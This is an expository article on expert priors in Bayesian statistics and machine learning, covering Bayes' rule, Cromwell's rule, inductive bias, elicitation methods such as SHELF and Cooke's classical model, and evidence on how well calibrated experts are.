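# Expert priors in machine learning: how human knowledge steers what a learning system finds

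## How a prior shapes what a learner concludes

An expert prior is knowledge that a person, such as a doctor, engineer or physicist, gives a learning system before the system has any data on the question at hand. The system may be a statistical model with a single unknown number or a large neural network. It then learns from examples, and its conclusions depend on both the examples and the prior.

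A prior matters most when data are scarce. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a drug company that wants to know how likely a new drug is to cause blood clots. Few patients have taken the drug, so the estimate will rest largely on what specialists already believe.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines earlier belief with data. Let θ be the unknown quantity, say the clotting rate, and y the data. The *prior*, p(θ), is how plausible each value of θ is before seeing the data. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of getting these data if θ had a given value. Multiplying the two for every value of θ, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the *posterior*, which is how plausible each value is after seeing the data.

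$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The term p(y) is the rescaling factor. A value of θ becomes more plausible to the extent that it made the data more probable than other values did. Statisticians call any procedure for getting p(θ) from a person *elicitation*. *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2024) traces work on it back to the 1960s.

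The same data can justify different conclusions. The blog post *Musicians drunks and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) compares a musician who names the composer correctly ten times out of ten with a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Both claims of skill become more credible, but the musician's remains much more credible because almost everyone thought it more likely to begin with.

### A worked example

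Suppose an expert, Ruth, expects some procedure to succeed in about 35 percent of trials. She can express this as a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Hers is Beta(7,13), which has a mean of 7/(7+13) = 0.35 and puts roughly two thirds of its probability between 0.25 and 0.45.

Updating a Beta prior means adding the number of successes to its first parameter and the number of failures to its second. After 12 successes in 20 trials, Ruth's posterior is Beta(19,21), with mean 0.475. With 120 successes in 200 trials, it would instead be Beta(127,93), with mean 0.577. The observed rate is 0.6 in both cases, but the larger sample brings her posterior mean much closer to it.

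A chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, derives the general formula. With a Beta(α, β) prior and y successes in n trials,

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot(\text{prior mean}) \;+\; \frac{n}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot\frac{y}{n}$$

So Ruth's opinion counts for as much as 20 trials. With 20 real trials, it gets half the weight, which is why 0.475 is midway between 0.35 and 0.6. With 200 real trials, it gets one eleventh of the weight.

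In the chapter's example, three friends guess what share of recent films pass the Bechdel test, which asks whether two women in a film talk to each other about something besides a man. One friend expects most films to fail and uses a Beta(5,11) prior. Another has no idea and uses the flat Beta(1,1), and an optimist uses Beta(14,1). Their prior means range from 0.31 to 0.93. After all three see the same sample of 99 films, of which 46 pass, their posterior means range from 0.44 to 0.53.

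This fading of the prior is a general result for models with a fixed number of unknowns. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), if the prior density is continuous and positive everywhere, then under regularity conditions the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on an estimate from the data alone, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points. According to the same text, the result often fails when the number of unknowns is infinite or grows with the data. It may therefore not hold for very large models.

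### Wrong weight and missing support

A second expert, Tom, has an opinion with the same shape as Ruth's, except that he is certain the rate cannot exceed 0.5 and cuts the curve off there. Both experts see the same trials.

| Successes | Ruth's mean | Tom's mean |
|---|---|---|
| no data yet | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.475 | 0.427 |
| 120 of 200 | 0.577 | 0.488 |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

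Tom's estimate rises slowly to 0.5 and never passes it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Tom's prior for a rate of 0.6 is zero, so his posterior for that rate is also zero, whatever the data. The *support* of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives any probability, and the posterior gives no probability to anything outside that set.

Tom's posterior also gets narrower. After 2,000 trials, more than 99 percent of it lies between 0.49 and 0.5, so anyone who looked only at the output would see a very precise estimate and no sign of a problem. When the truth lies outside a model, the posterior generally concentrates around the permitted value whose predictions come closest to the data. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, works out the mathematics for a broad class of such cases, defining closeness by the Kullback–Leibler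 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If the true rate is 0.6, Ruth and Tom were both wrong, but data can correct only Ruth's error. She gave the true rate too little weight, while Tom gave it none, which no amount of data can change. Even a very small weight would have made a large difference. If Tom had given rates above 0.5 a total probability of one in a thousand, spread evenly over them, 120 successes in 200 trials would have raised that probability to about one in three, and 240 in 400 to about 98 percent.

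The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule against Tom's mistake. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he suggests adding to the axioms of probability a requirement that no possibility get probability zero or, for continuous quantities, that the prior density be positive everywhere. Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland, quoted in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." Lindley exempts matters of logic. For example, once an accurate calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits can get probability zero.

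The rule against zero priors is easy to follow for a single rate but much harder for a whole model, as Lindley shows with a string of zeros and ones. A scientist who is certain that the string comes from a fair coin will still give even odds on the next digit after a hundred zeros in a row. The scientist can avoid this by treating the coin's bias as unknown, with a prior that is nonzero everywhere. But if the string instead runs 0, 1, 0, 1, the scientist will estimate the bias at one half and again give even odds, although the next digit looks obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the one before handles the alternation but fails on a string of repeated 011s. Each model gives zero density to patterns that the next one allows.

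So a prior can rule out possibilities without anyone declaring them impossible. The assumption that trials are independent, which most people would hardly notice making, rules out far more possibilities than Tom's ceiling did. Lindley advises working with a simple model and being ready to abandon it when the data look strange under it. That is sensible, but it relies on the person watching the model to catch the problem, rather than on the calculation itself.

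A prior probability of zero can also keep a learner from gathering evidence. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of someone who is absolutely sure that Jupiter has no moons. This person may never look through the telescope, or may look, see bright spots and dismiss them as an optical illusion. This is a small case of *narrowing*, in which possible findings are lost because a prior keeps anyone from considering or testing them.

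People may not reason this way. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, report two simple decision experiments in which people's judgements seem inconsistent with Cromwell's rule, and propose a different mathematics of probability to describe them. Whatever the merits of that proposal, anyone who collects priors has a practical reason for concern, because a program that has stored an expert's "impossible" as a zero will not revise it, even if the evidence becomes good enough to change the expert's mind.

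### Why every learner has a bias

Tom and Ruth wrote their priors down, but most machine-learning systems contain no written prior. These systems still can't rely on data alone, because data can't determine what happens in a case they don't include. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one rule over another that fits the training data equally well.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show why some such preference is unavoidable. Their example is a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does 0 go? Most people would say 0. But 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit those observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers. One of them is

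$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

where "mod 19" means keeping the remainder after division by 19. It matches all three observations and sends 0 to 9. A learner that began by giving every function the same probability would end with a probability of 1/19 on each answer, exactly where it started. Perfect neutrality learns nothing about unseen cases.

In the film example, the friend with the flat prior still learned well because that friend was neutral only about the pass rate. The friend could generalize because their model already assumed that all the films share one rate, which means each film carries information about the others.

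Learning a good bias from past tasks, as evolution seems to have done for animals, does not remove the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that guessing the next task from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies. The learner therefore has to start with some bias that does not come from the data.

A prior enters a learning system at many points. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists a network's architecture, the loss function that scores its errors, penalties on large or numerous weights, the training settings, and how the data is filtered and compressed beforehand. Engineers choose most of these for speed or convenience, and each one biases the result. Some biases are not chosen by anyone. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that common neural networks, when their weights are still random, already compute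 simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to steer an agent through mazes to an object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. In those mazes, a network that pursued crosses would have earned the same reward as one that pursued red things. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but give different results on new cases. Brown and Young then put two objects into each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape tended to guide the agents more strongly than colour, although neither the reward nor the programmers had specified this bias. Earlier research had found a similar bias in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network that Brown and Young used.

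The distinction between weight and support also applies to these unwritten biases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts two ways to keep a learner from fitting noise, which are to restrict the set of functions it may use or to keep the set wide and build in a soft preference for simple functions. Wilson recommends the soft preference on grounds of accuracy. As Tom's ceiling illustrates, the choice also affects whether the learner can recover from a wrong assumption, because more data can override a preference but can't lead the learner to a truth that its set excludes.

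### When new cases differ from old ones

An inductive bias has its largest effect where the training data are least informative. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it later encounters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector whose training pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand, and test pictures from the same fields would not reveal this fault.

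*Alignment-relevant generalization* concerns whether a system applies the intended aim or concept, rather than a stand-in for it, to cases unlike its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old spot. Going to that spot and collecting the coin had earned identical rewards in training, so only the agent's inductive bias could determine which goal it learned.

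### Three ways people supply a prior

A learner will have some bias regardless, so people who know the subject can try to supply a better one. The bias they supply takes three forms.

Experts can state a probability distribution, as Ruth did. For example, a baker might tell a shop's forecasting program that a new loaf will probably sell about thirty a day, and almost certainly between ten and sixty.

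Experts can constrain the model. Someone building a program to price houses may require that, with everything else equal, a larger floor area never lowers the price. Scientists do the same with physical laws and symmetries, which *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) counts among the ordinary ways of giving a neural network its inductive bias. If the program enforces the rule without exception, the rule removes every model that violates it from the prior's support. The program then can't predict that extra floor area lowers the price, even in a market where buyers avoid very large houses. If the program only penalizes violations, enough sales records can outweigh the penalty.

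Experts can also guide a search. For example, a cook might tell a program looking for the best oven temperature to start near 230 degrees. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that experimental scientists, unable to write their beliefs down as an explicit prior, often work this way. They propose hypotheses to test one after another, and their knowledge enters through the order of the guesses. Such advice can leave every possibility open in the program's model and still determine which results the program sees. If the advice never sends the search below 200 degrees, the program won't run the trial there that would have proved the cook wrong.

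## Turning expert judgement into a probability distribution

Ruth could state her opinion as a Beta distribution, but most doctors, engineers and ecologists can't. Someone has to ask them questions they can answer, then find a distribution that fits the answers. Mikkola and colleagues define elicitation as both the structured questioning and any computation needed to turn the answers into a prior. A statistician can also build a prior without elicitation, from the records of earlier trials.

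The process usually involves an expert, who knows the subject, and an analyst, who knows statistics, asks the questions and does the computing.

### The four stages

Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, which introduces a software package of that name, divide the process into setup, questioning, fitting and checking.

During setup, the analyst chooses a statistical model, recruits experts and decides what to ask them. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) gives the toxicity of a new substance in humans as a good subject, because people could measure it in theory but not in practice. The speed of light is unsuitable because physicists have already measured it, and so is the behaviour of a god, because no field has the expertise to predict it.

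The analyst can fix a value and ask the expert for a probability ("How likely is it that fewer than 30 percent of patients will get blood clots?") or fix a probability and ask for a value ("What rate is as likely to be too high as too low?"). Falconer and colleagues also describe a method that requires the expert to know less statistics, in which the analyst offers a choice between two bets. One pays A dollars if an event happens and costs B dollars if it doesn't. The other costs A dollars if the event happens and pays B dollars if it doesn't. An expert who prefers the first bet must think the event's probability is at least B/(A+B), which is 25 percent if A is 30 and B is 10. Further choices narrow the probability down, though tracing a whole distribution may take so many bets that the expert gets tired.

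Even a simple question can produce an impossible answer when the method treats a count as a continuous quantity. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine asking an expert how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The expert's middle estimate is one. The analyst also wants a low value, with only a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below it, and the only whole number below one is zero. Taken literally, an answer of zero means a 5 percent chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased. The analyst has to notice this and resolve it with the expert.

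The analyst fits a distribution to the expert's answers, then checks it by going over its implications with the expert. If the expert disagrees with them, they return to an earlier stage. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, elicited priors for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. As a check, they drew a picture of 100 imaginary patients, coloured by test result according to the experts' middle estimates. A neurologist may find it easier to notice too many positive tests in such a picture than to notice a strange parameter.

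### Parameters and observable quantities

Statisticians can ask experts about a parameter, which is a number inside a statistical model, such as the death rate in a model of survival. They call this *structural elicitation*. They can also ask about an observable quantity, such as how many of 100 patients are alive after two years, which they call *predictive elicitation*.

Experts usually find observable quantities easier, because those are what they deal with at work. *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* therefore recommends asking doctors what share of patients will survive to a set time. In the simplest survival model, patients die at a constant rate λ, and the share still alive after t years is

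$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A doctor who expects 60 percent of patients to be alive after two years implies that λ is −ln(0.6)/2, or about 0.26 a year, without having to think about λ. A trial also has a second treatment group, and the doctor's opinions about the two groups are probably linked. The paper's solution is to ask the doctor about the difference between the two survival rates and treat that difference as independent of the first group's rate.

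For some models, asking experts about parameters does not work. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of Bayesian neural networks, which can have thousands of parameters that an expert could not interpret. But Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024) point out in *Simulation-based prior knowledge elicitation for parametric Bayesian models* that experts sometimes know about parameters from earlier studies, and that not asking would waste that knowledge.

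The drawback of observable quantities is that the analyst must work backwards from them to a prior. In the survival example, one answer about data fixed one parameter. More often, the expert describes the data she expects while allowing for her own uncertainty about the parameters. Her answers then concern the *prior predictive distribution*,

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

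which averages the model's predictions over all the parameter values that the prior allows. Very different priors can have the same average.

If a doctor says that the next patient has a 35 percent chance of responding to a drug, that fixes the mean of the prior on the response rate but not its spread. Ruth's Beta(7,13) has a mean of 0.35. So does Beta(0.35,0.65), which puts most of its probability near 0 and 1, and so does a prior that puts all its probability on 0.35.

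A question about the next 20 patients is more informative. The expected number of responses is seven under all three priors, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.1 under certainty, 2.9 under Ruth's prior and 6.9 under Beta(0.35,0.65). The analyst can use the doctor's stated spread to choose among the priors, after allowing for the part due to chance.

When a model has several parameters, many more different priors can lead to the same predictions about the data. The analyst also needs to know how the expert's beliefs about the parameters are related, because learning that she was wrong about one might change her mind about another. The Gaussian copula, a standard way to describe these links, takes 210 numbers for a model with 20 parameters, which is more than any expert could supply carefully.

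### Fitting a curve to the answers

For a single parameter, fitting can take one line. In *moment matching*, the expert gives a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the analyst solves for the distribution that has them. For a Beta distribution,

$$\alpha+\beta = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1, \qquad \alpha = m(\alpha+\beta)$$

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which introduces a software package for clinical trials, converts an opinion with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 into a Beta(7.61, 14.14) distribution. This prior carries as much weight as about 22 observations. The arithmetic is easy, but few people have a good intuition for standard deviations.

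*Quantile matching* instead fits a distribution to the expert's statements about chances. In Penn's example, an expert believes that a response rate has a 25 percent chance of being below 0.20, a 60 percent chance of being below 0.35 and an 80 percent chance of being below 0.50. No Beta distribution satisfies all three statements, because a Beta has only two adjustable numbers. The analyst can choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, roughly Beta(2.04, 4.12). Rounding the parameters to Beta(2, 4) gives a fit that is almost as good.

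| Chance that the rate is below | Expert | Beta(2.04, 4.12) | Beta(2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 0.35 | 60% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The worst error in the cumulative probabilities is under three percentage points. It arises because Beta(2,4) can't fall as steeply after its peak as the expert's opinion does and still leave as much probability at the top. She puts 35 percent of her probability between 0.20 and 0.35, 20 percent between 0.35 and 0.50, and 20 percent above 0.50. Beta(2,4) puts 31, 24 and 19 percent in those ranges.

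Statisticians disagree about what to do with such a mismatch. Mikkola and colleagues favour asking for more answers than the curve needs. People answer imprecisely, so a compromise curve may represent an expert better than one that passes exactly through a few answers. A review of their preprint on the open peer review site PREreview objects that contradictions in the answers are just noise, which the facilitator should point out and help the expert correct. In Penn's example, though, the answers don't contradict each other. A more flexible curve could pass through all three points, so the mismatch comes from the analyst's choice of the Beta family.

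The choice of family also adds beliefs that the expert never stated. Beta(2,4) assigns about 0.7 percent probability to rates above 0.8, though nobody asked her about such rates. Asking might not have helped much, because people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. But the tails of a prior can matter a lot if the data are surprising.

In Penn's two examples, the expert's confidence matters more than a few points of misfit. Beta(2,4) has a mean of 0.33 and carries as much weight as six trials, while the moment-matched prior has a mean of 0.35 and carries as much weight as about 22. After 12 successes in 20 trials, their posterior means are 0.54 and 0.47. The two experts started with almost the same best guess but end up seven points apart because one claimed to be more certain. This is a concern because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

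### Reaching one prior by discussion

Analysts often consult several experts so that one person's quirks don't decide the result, and then need a single prior from the group. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of documents, templates and software for reaching that prior through discussion.

Williams and colleagues used this framework with three specialists in motor neurone disease, who had between eight and twenty-five years of research experience. A facilitator first trains the experts in probability with a practice problem. The experts then describe their evidence and declare their interests. Declaring interests was a sensible precaution here, as two of the three had helped write the grant application for the trial.

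Next, each expert individually estimates the lowest and highest plausible values of each unknown, its median, and its quartiles, which together with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. Asking for the extremes early should keep experts from fixing on a best guess and giving too narrow a range around it. The analyst fits a curve to each set of answers and shows all the curves to the group, and the experts discuss why the curves differ.

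In SHELF, the experts may still hold different opinions at the end. The facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence, which lets an expert give a colleague's argument some weight without accepting it. The group agrees on a distribution to represent that observer's beliefs, checks what it implies, and revises it if necessary.

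However, Hanea and Nane mention that discussion can suffer from dominating personalities and "halo effects", in which a general impression of someone affects how others judge that person's arguments. A group might therefore agree on the opinion of its most confident member.

### Weighting experts by a test

An analyst can avoid these problems by combining separate opinions with a formula. The usual one is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

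$$f(\theta) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Disagreement between experts makes the pooled prior wider. Penn pools the priors of two invented clinicians, one with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the other with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With equal weights, the pooled prior has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109, which is larger than either clinician's own.

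Another formula, the *logarithmic pool*, multiplies the distributions together after raising each to the power of its weight. This lets any one expert veto a possibility. If Ruth's distribution were pooled this way with that of Tom, who was certain that the rate couldn't exceed 0.5, the combined distribution would give no probability to higher rates. A linear pool with equal weights would give them about 4 percent, half of what Ruth gives them. Williams and colleagues chose the linear pool partly to avoid such vetoes.

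The statistician Roger Cooke's *classical model* uses a test to set each expert's weight. Besides the real questions, each expert answers *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives three values, which they judge the truth to have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. The truth should fall between the outer two values 90 percent of the time.

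The test produces a score for *statistical accuracy*. With ten seed questions, even a perfect judge of her own uncertainty should expect one miss. Colson and Cooke calculate that such a judge would have three or more misses with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002. This kind of probability, called a P-value, is the accuracy score, so a low value is bad. The full version measures how often the truth falls in each of the four intervals created by the expert's values, and compares those frequencies with the expected 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

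Someone could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so each expert also gets an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ones. TU Delft's *Information score*, a page of teaching material, gives the formula for one question:

$$I = \ln(U-L) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{d_i}$$

L and U are the ends of a range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, if available, with a margin of 10 percent on each side. The expert's three values cut this range into four intervals. Interval i has width dᵢ, and the expert gives it probability pᵢ, which is 0.05 for each outer interval and 0.45 for each inner one.

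The analyst weights each expert by the product of their accuracy and information scores. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100, Anna typically gives answers like 10, 40 and 60, and Ben gives answers like 30, 40 and 50. Their information scores are about 0.41 and 1.15. If Anna misses once in ten questions and Ben four times, and the analyst scores accuracy by misses alone, their accuracy scores are 0.65 and 0.013. Anna therefore gets about 95 percent of the weight and Ben 5 percent.

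Ben's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor accuracy, and the model's designers intended this. In practice, according to Colson and Cooke, information scores differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. With this cutoff, the weighting rule is designed so that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they really believe.

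Testing experts with seed questions assumes that people who do well on them will do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane recommend seed questions from the same subject and in the same format, but these may not exist. When experts judged how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only just begun to infect, analysts had to use questions about other pairs of parasites and oysters. A typical test can probably identify a very overconfident expert, but it has too few questions to rank two reasonably good ones. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in how well calibrated two experts are.

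In SHELF, consensus means that the experts agree on a distribution, whereas in the classical model it means that they agree in advance on a procedure and accept its result. Hanea and Nane call the second kind "rational consensus". Williams and colleagues point out that such a result may make little practical sense to the experts whose judgements produced it. In their small comparison, both methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best.

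### Adjusting a prior until simulated data look right

When a model has many parameters and the expert has described only data, there is usually no formula that leads back to a prior. Bockting and colleagues search for one by simulation. They start with a rough guess at the prior, whose shape depends on a list of numbers, λ, such as the mean and standard deviation for each parameter. The computer draws parameter values from this prior, simulates data with them, and summarizes the data in the same form as the expert's answers. It then adds up the mismatches:

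$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda) = \sum_m w_m\, D_m\big(t_m(\lambda),\, \hat{t}_m\big)$$

Here t̂ₘ is one of the expert's answers, tₘ(λ) is the corresponding summary of the simulated data, Dₘ measures how far apart they are, and wₘ is the weight given to that answer. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, changes λ a little in the direction that reduces the total. The cycle repeats until the total stops falling. The procedure doesn't require solving for λ directly from the expert's answers, so it works for many kinds of model.

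To test the method, Bockting and colleagues invented a prior, computed the answers that an expert with that prior would give, and checked whether the method could recover the prior from those answers. In one test, the answers described how many of 100 breast cancer patients would die within five years of surgery, depending on the number of lymph nodes with cancer. The method recovered the prior almost perfectly. It also succeeded with a regression model in which λ contained 14 numbers. The runs rarely took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop.

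These tests show that the conversion works when the answers are exact and consistent, which real experts' answers are not. Bockting and colleagues also chose questions informative enough to identify the prior.

Bockting and Bürkner model outcomes in three groups and imagine an expert who gives quartiles for each group and for the share of the variation that the groups explain. They first assume that each parameter has a separate prior of a standard shape, which leaves seven numbers to find. Five runs from different starting points produce nearly the same prior.

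They then let a neural network learn a joint prior of any shape, requiring only that the parameters be uncorrelated. Every run again reproduces the expert's answers, but the priors differ considerably in their spread. The expert's answers underdetermine the prior, just as training data can underdetermine a model. The agreement in the simpler example therefore came partly from the standard shapes the analyst had assumed.

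Bockting and Bürkner suggest showing the competing priors to the expert and asking more questions if some look implausible. If they all look plausible, the analyst can pick one or average them. Averaging takes the disagreement between the priors into account, but only further questions can reduce it. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024), which introduced the free-form version, averages over 30 runs and gives more weight to those with a smaller mismatch.

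### Why elicitation is little used, and what new tools change

Mikkola and colleagues say that, despite six decades of research, only a tiny fraction of the people who regularly use probabilistic models actively use elicitation tools. They give three main reasons, which in their view are about equally important. Most methods work only for particular kinds of model. The software doesn't connect to the programs in which people build their models. There are also no famous successes to attract money and users, and producing one would require better tools. This is their own assessment, since they know of no systematic study of the question.

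The review on PREreview offers less flattering explanations for the low use of elicitation. Many scientists want to appear objective, and many have so much data that the prior hardly matters. A researcher with a small dataset may also avoid a strong prior because it would make the new data look less important. Or elicitation might often not be worth the effort. Mikkola and colleagues partly agree, saying that the gain can be negligible when the model is simple and the data are informative. But elicitation is meant for cases where data are scarce.

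Some newer tools address the technical complaints. Bockting and Bürkner's package accepts many kinds of model and question, although users still have to write their model in code. Figueira, Conesa and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference*, show how to add expert opinions to models in R-INLA, an existing program that they use for data about places and times. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) fits a prior to made-up data that the expert considers typical, so she doesn't have to state any probabilities.

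Regulators may do more to increase demand. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance calls on companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold up under other priors. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) expects some trials, such as those for ultra-rare diseases, to rely on structured, carefully documented elicitation. Penn's package for this kind of work fits and pools experts' priors, tests whether they conflict with the data, tries out alternatives and writes a report for the regulator. Penn demonstrates it on an invented cancer trial, however, so the field still lacks a success story.

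*Distribird* (2026) describes a system that uses language-model agents instead of expert interviews. The agents search the scientific literature, weight each source by its relevance and fit a distribution to what they find. This saves experts a lot of time, but it misses any knowledge they haven't published.

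## How accurate elicited priors are

A prior can match an expert's answers exactly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose an analyst asks several doctors for a range for how often a new drug causes blood clots. Their ranges may be too narrow, so the true rate falls outside them more often than the doctors expect (*miscalibration*). The doctors may disagree, so the result depends on whose answer the analyst uses. Or their priors may contain a *hidden bias*, an error that the available data cannot reveal. Researchers have measured miscalibration and disagreement in some detail, but hidden bias is much harder to measure because the data needed to detect it are missing.

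### Most experts fail a test of calibration

The best evidence on calibration comes from the seed questions in Cooke's classical model, because analysts can look up the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered questions about their own fields, such as volcanoes, air traffic control and infectious disease. About three quarters of the experts failed the model's test of statistical accuracy at the 5 percent level. If all had been well calibrated, only about one in twenty would have failed. An earlier version of the analysis, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), reports that 133 of 516 experts passed.

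An expert can fail by giving ranges that are too narrow or by guessing consistently too high or too low, and the score doesn't show which. Passing doesn't prove much either. Suppose an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. On a ten-question test that counts only misses and fails anyone with four or more, she would still pass about 65 percent of the time.

Combining the distributions of badly calibrated experts can still give a well-calibrated one. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give results for 33 of the studies. The expert with the best overall score failed the calibration test in seven of them, while the equally weighted average of all the experts' distributions (the linear pool) failed in one. Overconfident experts are often confident about different values, so averaging their distributions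 produces a wide one.

This only works if the analyst averages the distributions. Many people average the ends of the ranges instead, which is easier. If one expert's range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each original range and which both experts consider very unlikely. Pools made this way failed the test in 18 of the 33 studies.

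Combined best guesses are also less accurate when analysts average the experts' middle estimates instead of pooling their full distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200, because a few very high guesses move an average much more than a median. Over 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging middle estimates typically produced 1.46 times the error of taking the median of an equally weighted pool.

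### Whether weighting the better experts helps

Researchers use cross-validation to check whether it helps to weight experts by their scores on the seed questions, because the answers to the real questions, which would be a better test, rarely arrive. With ten seed questions, they compute the weights from eight, score the experts' combined answers on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two.

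Weighting experts by performance gave a higher combined score for accuracy and information than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, and in 42 of the 49 in the later collection. But the gain came from narrower ranges. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably stay with equal weights.

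Earlier checks were less favourable. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found performance weights ahead in nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this method is unfair to his model, because leaving out a question always shifts weight towards whoever answered it badly. His example is a coin that comes up heads in half the tosses. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.2. If the analyst weights the experts by how probable they made the results, they get equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32 and heads 0.68, although the full data support 0.5 for each.

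Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring experts were just lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They conclude that luck may explain the differences in perhaps a fifth of the panels.

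So skill seems to carry over from one seed question to another, though not necessarily to the real questions. The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight at least once during cross-validation. Seven of those eight received all the weight in some runs and none in others, depending on which questions the analysts left out. This evidence supports the method more than it supports any particular set of weights. Cooke devised the model he is evaluating, although he has put the data online for others to check.

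### Anchoring

An irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman call this *anchoring*, and they also use it to explain overconfidence. In their account, people asked for a range start from their best guess and adjust too little in each direction, so the range is too narrow.

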